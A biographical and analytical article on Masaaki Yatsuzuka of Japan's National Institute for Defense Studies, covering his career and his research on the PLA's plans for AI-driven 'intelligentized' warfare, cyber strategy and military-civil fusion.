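# Masaaki Yatsuzuka: career and research on China's military

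## Education, posts and present role

Masaaki Yatsuzuka (八塚正晃) is a researcher at the National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS) in Tokyo, the research and teaching institute of Japan's Ministry of Defense. He studies Chinese politics and foreign policy. Since 2019, much of his writing has been about how China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), uses new technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI). The PLA is the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. His name also appears in English as Yatsuzuka Masaaki, in the Japanese order with the surname first.

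Two PLA terms recur in Yatsuzuka's work. Informatized warfare is war in which information networks link forces and decide the outcome. Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) is a coming form of war built on AI. Yasuyuki Sugiura, who works in Yatsuzuka's division at NIDS, gives a fuller definition of intelligentized warfare in *The Lessons of the Russo-Ukrainian War for the Chinese People’s Liberation Army* (2025), taken from a scholar at the PLA's National Defense University. It is war on land, at sea, in the air, in space, in cyberspace, across the electromagnetic spectrum and in the cognitive domain, using AI-equipped weapons and matching methods that rely on networks of connected devices. The cognitive domain means the perceptions and decisions of leaders, soldiers and the public. Citing articles by Yatsuzuka and another NIDS researcher, Masafumi Iida, Sugiura writes that in such a war people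 and machines would make decisions together, drones would attack in swarms, and each side would try to seize the initiative in the other's thinking. He also points out that, when he wrote, the PLA had not replaced informatized warfare with intelligentized warfare as its official doctrine.

### A research institute inside a ministry

In its 2026 brochure, NIDS describes itself as the ministry's think tank and Japan's only national institute for academic research on security. In the English journal *Security & Strategy*, NIDS (2026) calls itself the ministry's "core research and educational institution". Its main course lasts ten months and brings together officers of about colonel's rank, officials from the ministry and other agencies, company employees and officers from foreign forces. Another course, lasting about three weeks, is for generals, colonels and more senior officials. NIDS also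 keeps the country's largest archive on the Imperial Army and Navy.

The institute opened in August 1952 as the training institute of the National Safety Agency, a forerunner of the ministry, and took its present Japanese name in 1985. About 90 researchers and 80 administrators work there. The researchers are either civilians with academic training or officers of the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, and the two groups work together on security questions. Yatsuzuka's record contains no military post, which puts him among the civilians.

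Two recent decisions show that NIDS has both an academic and a government role. In August 2021 the education minister designated it a research institution for state research grants, so its staff can now apply for the same funding as university scholars. In December 2022 the government called in its new National Defense Strategy for a stronger research system in the Ministry of Defense and the Self-Defense Forces, centred on NIDS.

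Researchers sign their work. For example, a NIDS commentary of July 2026 on the Chinese coast guard's publicity abroad, *中国海警局等による対外情報発信の動向の一端* (2026), gives Yohei Goto's name, division and rank. Shinji Yamaguchi, Yatsuzuka and Rira Momma wrote the institute's *China Security Report 2023* together, and the author notes in the Japanese edition, *中国安全保障レポート 2023* (2022), attribute each section to one of the three. Yatsuzuka wrote most of the third chapter. Readers can therefore distinguish his arguments from those of his colleagues, which they could not do with an unsigned ministry paper.

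### Training and posts

NIDS's profile page, *Masaaki Yatsuzuka*, gives the fullest account of his career. He received a B.A. from Keio University's Faculty of Policy Management in 2008 and an M.A. from its Graduate School of Law in 2011. He was a visiting student at Peking University in 2009–10. From 2011 to 2013 he held a research fellowship from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, the state agency that funds academic research. Such fellowships are often held during doctoral study, but NIDS lists no doctorate, and the record doesn't show whether he began one.

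Yatsuzuka's first government post was as a researcher at Japan's consulate-general in Hong Kong, from 2013 to 2015. His NIDS profile next lists his appointment as a research fellow at the institute in 2016. The profile gives years but not months, so the gap between the two posts could be anywhere from a few weeks to about a year and a half. It can't be much longer, since his first NIDS commentary came out in July 2016.

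He remained a research fellow until 2021. NIDS lists a second post alongside the fellowship, as deputy director in the International Policy Division of the ministry's Bureau of Defense Policy in 2018–19. Around the same time there is a gap in his publications, with nothing in the profile between his contribution to the *China Security Report 2018* and a commentary of October 2019. That commentary, on China's 2019 defence white paper, was the first of his listed texts to discuss AI-driven war. The white paper is enough to explain the new subject, since in it Beijing named intelligentized warfare as the next form of war when it published the document in July 2019, but the dates alone don't show whether his year in the ministry also played a part.

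From 2020 to 2022 he also taught as an adjunct lecturer at Hosei University, a private university in Tokyo. NIDS made him a senior research fellow (主任研究官) in 2021.

In 2022–23 he was a visiting fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a defence think tank in Canberra. NIDS regularly sends researchers, mainly younger and mid-career ones, to institutes and universities abroad, and ASPI is one of its exchange partners. Its partners also include the PLA's National Defense University and Academy of Military Science, whose textbooks and dictionaries are standard reading for students of Chinese doctrine. He kept his position in Tokyo during the fellowship, and author notes from November 2022 list him as a senior research fellow in the China Division.

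Before his year in Australia, he had written mostly for NIDS's own series and for other Japanese institutes. Between 13 October 2022 and 20 February 2023, he wrote or co-wrote six short articles for *The Strategist*, ASPI's online commentary site, on subjects including the Communist Party's constitution, military AI and the seventieth anniversary of NIDS.

### Two divisions since 2025

Yatsuzuka works in both the China Division and the Policy Simulation Division of NIDS, according to its English list of researchers dated 1 October 2025, NIDS (2025). The Japanese list of 6 January 2025, *防衛研究所所属研究者専門分野一覧* (2025) (roughly, "NIDS researchers and their fields"), places him only in the China Division, as does the 1 April edition, so his second assignment began between 1 April and 1 October 2025.

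NIDS's Japanese list of 8 April 2026 places Yatsuzuka in both the China Division and the Policy Simulation Division. The English list of the same day, NIDS (2026), places him only in the China Division. It also includes Yu Harada, a specialist in maritime and cyber security, in the Policy Simulation Division, while the Japanese list does not. The English list is probably wrong. Both men were in the Policy Simulation Division in October 2025, so someone updating the English page may have deleted the wrong name. NIDS's Japanese list of 3 August 2026 again has Yatsuzuka in that division and not Harada.

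None of this amounts to a promotion. The lists give each researcher's division and fields of study, but they don't give Yatsuzuka's rank. Double entries are not unusual. Yuji Maeda, for example, appears in 2026 under both Defense Policy and Policy Simulation. Yoshihide Matsuura holds the separate post of head of policy simulation. Yatsuzuka signed a commentary in January 2025 as senior research fellow, the title he had held since 2021.

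Policy simulation is a method for thinking through decisions in advance. Participants discuss how their own country should respond to an imaginary scenario and how the other countries involved would react, with the aim of producing ideas for real policy problems. According to NIDS, the method was developed mostly in the United States, where defence and foreign policymakers use it widely. The division in Tokyo writes the scenarios, guides the discussion and drafts the report afterwards. It also works with foreign institutes and studies new techniques. Simulations form part of both of the institute's courses, and since 2022 NIDS has hosted Connections Japan, a conference for practitioners. A China specialist such as Yatsuzuka would be useful for working out how Beijing would respond to a Japanese move, but this is an inference from the method, not a description of his duties.

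Yatsuzuka still works mainly in the China Division, a group of five within the Area Studies Department. He did not move to the department for "advanced domains", which NIDS created in April 2026 from its old department of theoretical studies to cover space, cyberspace, economic security and the military use of new technology. The August 2026 list gives his fields as Chinese politics and diplomacy, contemporary Chinese history and the international relations of East Asia. It does not list AI or the PLA among them, whereas it gives the effect of AI on military operations as the field of Koki Kawamura, who is in the new department, and Chinese defence policy as Sugiura's. Yatsuzuka approaches military technology as a scholar of Chinese politics, and the subtitle of his main English article on intelligentized warfare, "The Politics on China's Military Strategy", fits that background.

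### What he has written about

NIDS lists twenty publications by Yatsuzuka, the earliest from July 2016 and the latest from February 2023. More than half date from the last fourteen months of that period. The list starts with his arrival at the institute, so it omits anything he published as a student and fellow. Contemporary Chinese history is one of his stated fields, but none of the listed titles is a historical study.

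He began with the July 2016 commentary on China's maritime militia, the fishermen and other civilian seafarers whom the state organises as an auxiliary force. He returned to the subject in January 2023 with an article for *The Strategist* on how the militia exploits the grey zone, meaning coercion kept below the threshold of armed conflict.

Yatsuzuka then wrote about cyberspace, in a commentary on China's basic view of cybersecurity (the profile dates it 24 May without a year, but its number in the series suggests 2017) and in three pages on cyber relations between China and the United States in the *China Security Report 2018*. In 2022 the journal *Asia-Pacific Review* published his article on China's efforts to win "discourse power" online. In Chinese politics, the phrase means the ability to get one's own account of events accepted and to set the terms of debate. With this article he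 moved from network security to online opinion, a subject closely related to the cognitive domain, which he covered in the *China Security Report 2023* later in 2022.

His job covers China's conduct as a whole, and he has written about the Middle East as well as military technology. In April 2021 he contributed a paper on the region's importance in Chinese foreign policy to a volume from the JIME Center, a Japanese institute for Middle Eastern studies. That June, in a report for the Japan Institute of International Affairs, he asked whether China could practise great-power diplomacy there. In September 2022 he asked in the online magazine *Think China* whether China would become an "empire by invitation" in the region.

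The largest group of publications concerns technology and the armed forces. It includes the October 2019 commentary, a December 2020 article in *Think China* on whether the PLA's "smart warfare" transformation could succeed, a May 2021 commentary on an innovation-driven PLA, and the January 2022 journal article on intelligentized warfare. He was also lead author of the *China Security Report 2021*, on China's military strategy. The group also includes two February 2023 articles on the military use of China's weather balloons, published in the weeks after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. He wrote one alone, for *Think China*, which connects the balloons with military-civil fusion, China's national strategy of tying civilian industry and research to military needs. He wrote the other, for *The Strategist*, with Tilla Hoja and Albert Zhang.

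The English profile leaves out some of his work in Japanese. In their author notes, Yamaguchi and colleagues list a chapter titled 「人民解放軍は暴走しないのか」 ("Will the PLA not run out of control?"), from a book on Xi Jinping's China that the University of Tokyo Press published in 2022. They also list an October 2020 article on intelligentized warfare in the institute's Japanese journal. Its title is close to that of the January 2022 English article, so anyone who dates his views from the English text alone will put them more than a year too late.

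He has continued along the same lines since the profile's last entry. In 2024 he and four co-authors wrote *From Ukraine to East Asia*, a Japanese report from Keio University's Center for Strategy on war in the new domains. His chapter examines what China has learned from the war in Ukraine. Sugiura describes it as a study of lessons in space, cyberspace and the cognitive domain that takes account of Chinese researchers' own observations. The January 2025 commentary that he signed as senior research fellow, *中国における「軍事の智能化」の現段階* (2025), examines the current stage of China's "military intelligentization", the PLA's programme of putting AI and related technology to military use. He wrote it for a study group on China and Taiwan at the Nakasone Peace Institute, a policy institute in Tokyo, more than five years after his first commentary on the subject.

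## His reading of China's plans for AI-driven war, 2019–2022

Yatsuzuka finished his first text on AI-driven war on 20 August 2019. It examines the defence white paper that the Chinese government had published less than four weeks earlier. NIDS issued the text as number 105 in its commentary series, in Japanese on 2 September as *中国の国防白書 2019 と智能化戦争* (2019) and in its own English translation on 10 October. The translation uses "intelligent warfare" for what his later work calls "intelligentized warfare".

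In 2019 China published its first defence white paper since 2015. The press focused on its hard line on Taiwan and territorial disputes, but Yatsuzuka was more interested in half a sentence about how war was changing. In 2015 the government had written that war was evolving faster towards informatization. In 2019 it repeated this and added that intelligentized warfare was "on the horizon" or, in a closer rendering of his Japanese, that its first signs could be seen. Yatsuzuka asked what the addition would mean for Chinese defence policy.

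### From people's war to a new guideline

The commentary starts with a short history because Yatsuzuka holds that the PLA fits its strategy to its surroundings and to the kind of war it expects. Under Mao Zedong, the PLA planned for "people's war", a long struggle in which it would draw a stronger enemy deep into Chinese territory. Under Deng Xiaoping, this became "people's war under modern conditions", which moved the defence of the homeland beyond the border. Under Jiang Zemin, the PLA studied how American forces had used high technology in the Gulf War and adopted the concept of "local wars under high-tech conditions". It focused on local wars because China now put economic growth first and wanted to avoid all-out war. Under Hu Jintao, the PLA turned its attention to the information systems that connect weapons, services and commanders, and prepared for "local wars under conditions of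 informatization". For details, Yatsuzuka refers readers to *Active Defense* (2019), a history of Chinese strategy by the American political scientist Taylor Fravel.

If strategy follows the form of war, a new description of war should lead to a new strategy. Yatsuzuka saw a sign of one in the changed name of the PLA's "military strategic guideline". The guideline is secret, but it normally sets the PLA's basic military thinking and directs its doctrine, organisation and training. The 2015 white paper referred to a guideline "in the new situation", while the 2019 paper referred to one "for a New Era". The newer phrase had begun to appear in the PLA's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, around January 2019. He inferred that the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces, might have adopted a new guideline around then, probably with intelligentized warfare in mind.

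He was right that the strategy had changed. As confirmation that China changed it in 2019, Wuthnow and Fravel (2022), in *China's Military Strategy for a 'New Era'*, cite a senior official in the commission's Joint Staff Department and an article in the journal *China Military Science*. Yatsuzuka had inferred the change from a difference in wording a year before the US Department of Defense reported it in 2020. The department relied on remarks by Xi Jinping.

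The evidence for what he thought the guideline contained is weaker. Wuthnow and Fravel found the guideline consistent with earlier strategy, and they attribute its framing to Xi's consolidation of power, growing threats from the United States and Taiwan, and the PLA's new structure. In *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization* (December 2024), Chai and Hsieh, two researchers at a Taiwanese defence institute, still treated a switch from winning informatized wars to winning intelligentized ones as something the PLA might do in future. Yatsuzuka's cautious wording leaves open the possibility that the commission had a future kind of war in mind while ordering the PLA to prepare for the present kind.

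He was also cautious in judging opinion inside the PLA. The term had entered Chinese papers and newspapers around 2017, and debate picked up after Xi called for faster military intelligentization that autumn. Yatsuzuka could not tell how far the PLA had worked out how the new kind of war differed from informatized warfare, or how to respond to it. He concluded from the white paper only that there was "a certain level of consensus" on preparing for it.

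### Following others, keeping wars local

Wang Peng, a deputy chief of staff in the Eastern Theater Command's army headquarters, argued that the PLA would have to win "control of intelligence" (制智权), by analogy with control of the sea and the air. "Intelligence" here means the capacity to think and decide, not espionage. Wang wanted the PLA to bring AI into operations and training as well as weapons. Yatsuzuka thought the Strategic Support Force, which the PLA had created in late 2015, would probably be the core of such a war effort, and that the PLA's strength in it would depend on the whole country's science and technology. A roadmap for Made in China 2025, the government's plan for producing advanced core technology at home, set a target for Chinese suppliers to be able to meet over 60 per cent of domestic demand for core information equipment in the AI field by 2025. In its 2017 AI plan,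 the State Council called for AI to support command, military simulation and defence equipment.

Yatsuzuka nevertheless described China as a follower, based on what Chinese authors had written. A commentator in *PLA Daily* had warned in December 2017 that the race towards intelligentized warfare was speeding up, and pointed to an American robotics roadmap of 2013 and a Russian plan for military robots announced in 2014. Other Chinese writers also repeatedly cited the United States and Russia as precedents. This is good evidence of where PLA thinkers looked for models, but it doesn't establish who was ahead in the technology. *Innovation in the New Era of Chinese Military Power*, published in The Diplomat in 2019, gives a similar reading of the 2015 white paper, in which Beijing worried that major powers were "speeding up their military transformation". The article takes this as an apparent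 reference to the Third Offset Strategy, an American effort launched in late 2014 to preserve the US military lead through new technology.

Yatsuzuka thought the Communist Party expected to fight a local war with these weapons, because it relies on sustained economic growth for its legitimacy and growth needs a stable international environment. If a conflict does break out, the party has to stop it from harming the economy. He argued that this is why the PLA pays so much attention to deterrence and controlling escalation, and why Beijing finds the coast guard and maritime militia so useful, since they can press its claims at sea without starting a battle. He noted that the 2019 white paper put less weight on controlling escalation than the 2015 one had, but still included it.

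He then found Chinese authors who wanted to use AI in this kind of activity. Staff at the PLA's academy for border and coastal defence had argued in 2018 that AI-based defence of distant waters was inevitable. They expected unmanned patrols to need fewer people, AI to handle sudden incidents accurately, and China to face less public pressure at home and abroad and gain the initiative in politics and diplomacy. In the English translation, they hope instead to "seize control of international conflicts", which sounds much more aggressive than Yatsuzuka's Japanese.

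Yatsuzuka was less optimistic than the academy's staff. Drones, which China had already flown near Japan, strain the country that has to respond to them and leave room for misunderstanding. He thought incidents would become more complicated, politically and legally, if AI flew the drones instead of a remote operator. A tool that the staff valued for keeping incidents under control could therefore make incidents harder to control, which is a problem for a party that needs to keep its conflicts small.

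Yatsuzuka saw friction with Western countries, above all the United States, as the main obstacle to the party's roadmap, which he thought looked difficult. Ambitious and exclusive policies such as Made in China 2025 had caused the friction, and if it lasted, it could damage the growth on which the party's legitimacy rests. In 2019 he expected the harm to come through the economy and did not discuss the supply of chips. Later writers describe a more direct effect. Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, wrote in *The Diplomat* in November 2022 that American restrictions on semiconductors would be a heavy blow to Chinese AI and to the PLA's plans for it. The Ministry of Defense also published the article in Japanese. Chai and Hsieh count American technology controls among the reasons why China can't soon close the gap in military AI.

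He ended, however, by arguing that military reform and technological progress under Xi had gone further than most people in Japan had expected. In the Japanese text, he added that a rapid advance towards intelligentized warfare can't be ruled out. The translation turns this possibility into a finding, calling it "undeniable" that the PLA's progress has been rapid. The Japanese original is therefore the better source for quoting him on the speed of China's progress.

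### The journal article of 2020 and 2022

A year later Yatsuzuka wrote about the subject at greater length in a journal that uses anonymous referees. "PLA's Intelligentized Warfare" appeared in Japanese in October 2020, in the second issue of *Anzenhosho Senryaku Kenkyu* (pages 15–34), and in English in January 2022, in NIDS's *Security & Strategy* (pages 17–36). The English journal publishes selected translations, and NIDS warns that authors may have updated parts of them. The Japanese subtitle refers to a debate over China's military strategy, while the English one uses "politics" instead of "debate".

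He asked how the idea of intelligentized warfare had changed China's strategy and whether the PLA could carry that strategy out. He summarises his answer in an abstract in NIDS's *英文要旨 (Summaries in English)* (2020). The idea spread through the PLA as it watched the American Third Offset Strategy, and Xi's leadership adopted the new guideline in 2019 with intelligentized warfare in mind. The leadership regards AI as the key to winning future wars and hopes to overtake the American military by getting ahead in a new revolution in military affairs. Preparing for such a war will change the PLA's units, doctrine and training, and the whole government supports the effort, partly through military-civil fusion.

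Compared with the commentary, Yatsuzuka now stated as fact that the guideline had been adopted, and he gave more weight to China's ambition to overtake the country it had been following. The two positions are compatible, since a military can take an idea from its rival and still hope to put it into practice first. Chinese theorists themselves saw a rare chance for "leapfrog development", according to *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, from the American defence think tank CSBA.

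The obstacles also differ. In 2019 they were mostly outside the PLA, in foreign friction and its cost to the economy, whereas in the article they are inside it. Yatsuzuka argues that the turn to intelligentized warfare may disrupt Xi's military reform in the short term. In the long term, the PLA will have trouble training the right people, it lacks experience of war, and the new way of fighting may conflict with its character as the army of a party. This last concern is probably about political control. The Communist Party wants commanders who answer to it, and it is unclear how a machine that makes military decisions would do so.

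Other authors have mostly used the article as a guide to Chinese sources. Yoshikazu Watanabe, the head of a private Japanese security institute, relies on it in *中国のAI 軍事革命（智能化戦争への挑戦）* (2025) for a path to intelligentized warfare in three stages:

- **To 2020.** The PLA applies AI mainly to equipment. It upgrades existing weapons and adds some new systems, especially aids to decision-making. Weapons become more precise and need fewer people.
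- **To 2030.** Equipment becomes autonomous. Unmanned systems carry out joint operations with one another and work closely with crewed ones, AI spreads through attack and defence, and war itself gradually changes.
- **To 2045.** AI helps to manage resources across the whole government, and forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space, in cyberspace and across the electromagnetic spectrum link up quickly and coordinate closely.

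Watanabe judges that at the start of 2025 the PLA was still in the stage due to end in 2020, and that it would struggle to complete the next one by 2030. The PLA may well be behind this timetable, but that doesn't mean it is behind the party's goals. The timetable is not Yatsuzuka's and is not known to be official. As Watanabe notes, it comes from an article by Cai Mingchun and Lü Shoukun in the Chinese journal *National Defense Technology* in February 2017, months before Xi's call for faster intelligentization. The party set different dates in October 2017, when it promised to complete military modernisation by 2035 and to have "world-class" forces by the middle of the century.

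Takagi uses the article more broadly, citing it for the areas in which PLA officers and strategists hope to apply AI. He lists autonomous weapons, including swarms; processing large amounts of information; faster decisions; and influence over how people think. American strategists also discuss the first three, but Takagi considers the fourth distinctively Chinese. In the English version of his own article, published by the Hudson Institute, he writes that the PLA now intends to pursue mechanization, informatization and intelligentization in parallel. This newer idea complicates any account that treats them as successive stages, because the PLA would not need to finish equipping its forces with modern vehicles and networks before introducing AI.

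### Iida on what machines should decide

NIDS published Yatsuzuka's article alongside one by his colleague Masafumi Iida, in both languages. Iida's *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* cites Commentary 105 among earlier studies and draws on similar sources, chiefly *PLA Daily* and other Chinese newspapers and journals. Yatsuzuka examines what the leadership has decided and what might stop it, while Iida describes disagreements among PLA authors, which give some idea of how much the "certain level of consensus" of 2019 had left unresolved.

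Chinese military writers disagreed about how much intelligentized warfare would differ from earlier warfare. Li Minghai of the National Defense University saw a break as sharp as the one between swords and firearms. Two writers from the PLA's infantry college saw a continuation, calling intelligentized warfare the highest form of informatized warfare. Iida traces the split to different expectations of AI. Those who think it will soon match or surpass human intelligence expect a wholly different kind of war, while those who think it will remain an aid to people expect gradual change.

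The debate about command shows the same uncertainty. In April 2019, Yuan Yun and two co-authors, all from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, proposed in *PLA Daily* to divide decisions between people and AI by level. At the tactical level, where a commander picks targets and permits attacks, they would give AI the central role because people react too slowly for work such as air, missile and network defence. People would still take direct command when an action is politically sensitive, has a special objective or takes place in complex conditions. At the campaign level, which covers planning, assigning tasks and allocating resources, they would give AI part of the authority. At the strategic level, they argued, AI should only assist, and people should keep control of personnel, of when fighting starts and stops, and of weapons that can cause mass casualties, however good the technology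 becomes.

In Iida's survey, Li Minghai went further and imagined that networks might eventually make strategic decisions with no human involvement. Wang Ronghui, of the PLA's academy for armoured forces, argued by contrast that people would always be the decisive factor, since machines can't equal human creativity and flexibility. Iida found that most authors expected people and AI to decide together, and that there was still a firmly entrenched view that people should have the final say at high levels. He saw no consensus beyond that. PLA authors had not even agreed on a term for joint decisions by people and machines, and Iida records three.

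He found nobody arguing that AI would matter little, and hardly any dispute that unmanned systems would lead the fighting at the front while people directed them from the rear.

### What PLA texts can show

Both men read what Chinese officers and defence scholars chose to publish. Such texts are good evidence of which ideas were in circulation, when a term arrived and where authors disagreed. Yatsuzuka dated the new guideline, his best result, by noticing when a phrase entered the PLA's newspaper. The PLA gives outsiders few other sources. In *War on the Rocks* in June 2020, Michael Dahm called the Chinese military opaque about its AI strategy and intentions, and turned to the same internal debate.

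How much a text reveals about official intent depends on who issued it. CSBA describes the theorists' writings as "not authoritative", though a useful glimpse of PLA thinking. Many are also vague. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), by the American research organisation CNA, surveyed 52 articles published between October 2017 and December 2020 and found that most authors never explicitly defined the term. The National Defense University's textbook for senior officers, *Science of Military Strategy*, carries more weight than a newspaper column. Its August 2020 revision added material on intelligentization, according to China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*. In *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, Mayer (2025) sees the revision as a decisive turn in doctrine. That claim goes too far if doctrine means what the PLA has officially adopted. Iida still describes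 informatized warfare as the PLA's official view of future war in the English version of his article, published more than a year after the textbook.

An officer's call for AI to run missile defence does not show whether any unit has such a system, whether it works, or whether its crew would trust it. Commentary 105 contains only a little evidence of what the PLA has fielded. Yatsuzuka mentions a swarm of 67 drones shown at the Zhuhai air show in 2016 and a flight of 119 by a state electronics company the following year. These demonstrations showed that Chinese engineers could fly drones in a group under conditions they had chosen. Judging what the PLA could do in a war would take evidence of purchases, deliveries to units and realistic exercises.

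In 2025, Watanabe wrote that the PLA had been optimistic about AI-driven war around 2018, and that foreign researchers came to share that optimism and published enthusiastic papers of their own. He had based an article on those papers. Yatsuzuka read many of the same kinds of text in those years but drew a list of difficulties from them.

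## The China Security Reports of 2021 and 2023

NIDS has published the *China Security Report* since March 2011. Each issue takes a single theme and a longer view than the institute's *East Asian Strategic Review*, which follows events from year to year. A few specialists on China and Taiwan wrote the early issues, which mostly covered Chinese diplomacy, maritime policy and the modernisation of the PLA. From the seventh issue, NIDS brought in experts on other regions and subjects. The report draws on open sources and is published in Japanese, English and Chinese.

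NIDS (2020) chose Yatsuzuka as lead author for the eleventh issue, the *China Security Report 2021*, published in November 2020. He wrote the introduction, the second chapter, on cyber strategy, and the conclusions. He and Hiroshi Iwamoto wrote the fourth chapter, on military-civil fusion, but NIDS does not specify who wrote which parts. Rira Momma, then director of the Regional Studies Department, led the editorial team, with Iida as his deputy.

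Momma also wrote the first chapter, on intelligentized warfare, a subject close to that of Yatsuzuka's own articles. In Momma's account, forces in an informatized war strike physical targets based on human judgment. In an intelligentized war, AI and game theory would help commanders work out the enemy's intentions, and the targets would include the enemy's perceptions. Yasuhito Fukushima wrote the third chapter, on space.

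In his introduction, Yatsuzuka asks what place advanced technology has in China's military strategy and how it will affect other countries. As in his journal article from the previous month, he thinks the PLA sees a chance to overtake the American military while the form of war is changing. Here he describes this with a phrase from *PLA Daily*, "overtake at the bend" (弯道超车).

### Why the PLA wants information dominance

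In his cyber chapter, Yatsuzuka returns to the lessons the PLA drew from the Gulf War and later American campaigns. By December 2002 Jiang Zemin was telling the Central Military Commission that war was moving from mechanized to informatized forms. Once every unit and headquarters depends on a shared network, war becomes a contest between two systems, and an army can disable its enemy by breaking the links between its forces instead of destroying them one by one. Hu Jintao called this "systems confrontation" in 2006.

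In such a contest, the PLA aims for "information dominance". Yatsuzuka cites the American analyst Dean Cheng, who describes it as gathering and using information faster and more accurately than the opponent, and so shaping how friends, enemies and third parties see events. Qi Shiquan, a PLA major general, divides it into electromagnetic, cyber and psychological dominance. PLA researchers had drawn lessons from the use of social media in the Arab Spring and in Russia's seizure of Crimea.

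Yatsuzuka infers from PLA textbooks how cyber operations would fit into a war. They begin in peacetime, when units probe an enemy's networks for weak points. They may also be the first strike, because an enemy without its command network loses control of its weapons. They suit a leadership that wants short, limited wars, since PLA authors believe an early advantage in cyberspace could bring victory with little or no fighting.

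He saw problems with that last belief. The 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* describes cyber warfare as more likely to break out than other kinds because it is cheap and low-risk. Some analysts think the PLA may regard an attack that causes no physical damage as a defensive measure that does not escalate a war, but the country under attack might see it very differently. Deterrence is also difficult. The Chinese term, *weishe* (威慑), covers forcing an opponent to act as well as stopping it from acting, and PLA authors propose to do this by displaying cyber weapons, exercises and even past attacks. But a cyber weapon is valuable because it is secret, so Yatsuzuka left open how well such signals would work.

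He acknowledges that he relied on writings by PLA members and earlier research because cyber capabilities are invisible and attacks are hard to trace.

### The Strategic Support Force and its weak points

The PLA created the Strategic Support Force in late 2015 and split it up in 2024. Yatsuzuka thought it had three basic tasks: to supply joint operations with information, to win information dominance, and to turn new technology into military capability.

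The PLA assembled the force largely from existing units. Before Xi's reforms, one department of the General Staff handled technical reconnaissance in cyberspace, another handled electronic attack, and a third defended information systems. The new force took over all three jobs so that the same organisation could find a target, attack it and protect its own side. Its Network Systems Department covered cyber and electronic warfare, and its Space Systems Department launched, tracked and controlled satellites. The force probably also took over a base for the "Three Warfares", the PLA's name for its work on public opinion, psychology and law.

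The force reported directly to the Central Military Commission, but Yatsuzuka thought it ranked below the army, navy, air force and rocket force. It would train people and buy equipment in peacetime, and during a war it would supply units to the five regional theatre commands, which run operations. Other analysts, however, expected the force to keep control of national-level operations. The PLA had disclosed little about any of this, and much of Yatsuzuka's description of the structure comes from media reports and American research.

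Building networks also made the PLA more vulnerable. Since the 1990s it had installed foreign equipment, and some Chinese authors complained that the country had become a "cyber colony". According to a Chinese research centre that Yatsuzuka cites, foreign suppliers such as IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Symantec still provided over 98 per cent of China's backup and disaster-recovery systems in 2018. PLA experts feared that American products contained hidden software that Washington could use against China's power, finance and telephone networks.

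This dependence also limited China's attack capabilities. PLA leaders had wanted an "assassin's mace" (杀手锏), a weapon that lets the weaker side offset a stronger enemy's advantages, since watching American and NATO operations in 1998 and 1999. Yatsuzuka cites the Italian scholar Simone Dossi, who argues that a cyber version would require China to innovate in core technologies such as operating systems. China also had too few cyber specialists. It trained about 15,000 a year against a demand of at least 700,000, and the Strategic Support Force was losing staff to private companies.

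### How military-civil fusion works

The party wanted civilian industry to help fill these gaps. In their chapter, Yatsuzuka and Iwamoto describe two movements within military-civil fusion. The armed forces pass technology and production to civilian firms (军转民), and civilian firms enter defence work (民参军). The first was stronger in the 1980s, when Deng Xiaoping put the economy ahead of the military. Civilian goods rose from 8.2 per cent of the defence industry's output in 1979 to 70 per cent in 1989. The leadership then concluded from the Gulf War that it needed civilian technology in its weapons. Xi made fusion a national strategy in 2015, as slower growth was putting pressure on the defence budget and private companies were developing much of the technology that the PLA wanted.

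The system that the two authors describe runs from the party leadership down to the provinces:

| Level | Main bodies | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Party | Central Commission for Military-Civil Fusion Development, founded in January 2017 with Xi as chair | Sets the overall plan |
| Military | Military-Civil Fusion Bureau and Science and Technology Commission, both under the Central Military Commission | Bring civilian firms into defence work; promote new weapons |
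| Government | State Administration for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense; the industry ministry's fusion department | Move military technology into civilian use; coordinate ministries |
| Provinces | Party committees and local guidance bodies | Carry out the plan |

Xi's central commission matters mainly because of its members, who include the military's top officers, the finance minister and the head of the main economic planning agency. Under Hu Jintao, no body could make ministries and provinces cooperate, and the industry ministry's department was too junior to do it.

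The government also made it easier for companies to enter the market. Private firms had needed up to four permits for defence work, and reforms in 2015 and 2017 merged or dropped some of them. By March 2016, more than 1,000 private companies held the certificate for weapons research and production, 127 per cent more than at the end of 2010.

The chapter's best example of a result is the *Shandong*, China's first home-built aircraft carrier. A party official at the shipyard said that 412 of the 532 organisations involved came from outside the military sector, a "fusion rate" of 77 per cent. The 412 include state-owned enterprises and research institutes, so the figure does not measure how much private companies contributed.

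Yatsuzuka and Iwamoto found many problems at lower levels. Chinese scholars complained that the military and local governments did not coordinate with each other. A website that advertised PLA contracts to private firms listed 30 regional telephone numbers in March 2020, but only half of the lines were officially open. China had no comprehensive law on fusion, partly because ministries, provinces and the military were protecting their own interests. Pricing was a deeper problem. The rules guaranteed defence contractors a profit in proportion to their costs, so they had little reason to cut those costs. The strategy relied on market competition to save money, but there was still little competition in the defence industry.

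### The Western response and Yatsuzuka's conclusions

Fusion caused difficulties for foreign governments, whose export rules depended on telling civilian goods and buyers from military ones. The two authors give the example of Dynex, a British semiconductor company. A subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned railway manufacturer gained control of Dynex in 2008 and acquired its power chip technology. American researchers later reported that this technology had helped the Chinese navy develop an electromagnetic catapult for launching aircraft from carriers.

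In August 2018 the United States extended its investment screening to deals that give a foreign buyer access to sensitive technology but not control of the company. It also tightened export controls on emerging technologies and put more Chinese firms on its restricted list. In Europe, the Chinese company Midea's takeover of the German robot maker KUKA in 2016 had a similar effect on opinion, and in March 2019 the European Union approved a common framework for screening investments. Each member state kept the final decision, so Yatsuzuka and Iwamoto thought the European system less effective than the American one.

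In the conclusions, Yatsuzuka mainly argues that China faces a dilemma. It wants to make its own core technology because relying on foreign technology leaves its forces vulnerable. But it still lacks some of the skills and needs exchanges with Western countries to acquire them. The harder it pushes for military advantage, the more those countries restrict the exchanges. In Commentary 105, he had expected friction with the West to hurt China mainly by slowing its growth. Restricted exchanges were a more direct source of harm, and one that foreign governments could control.

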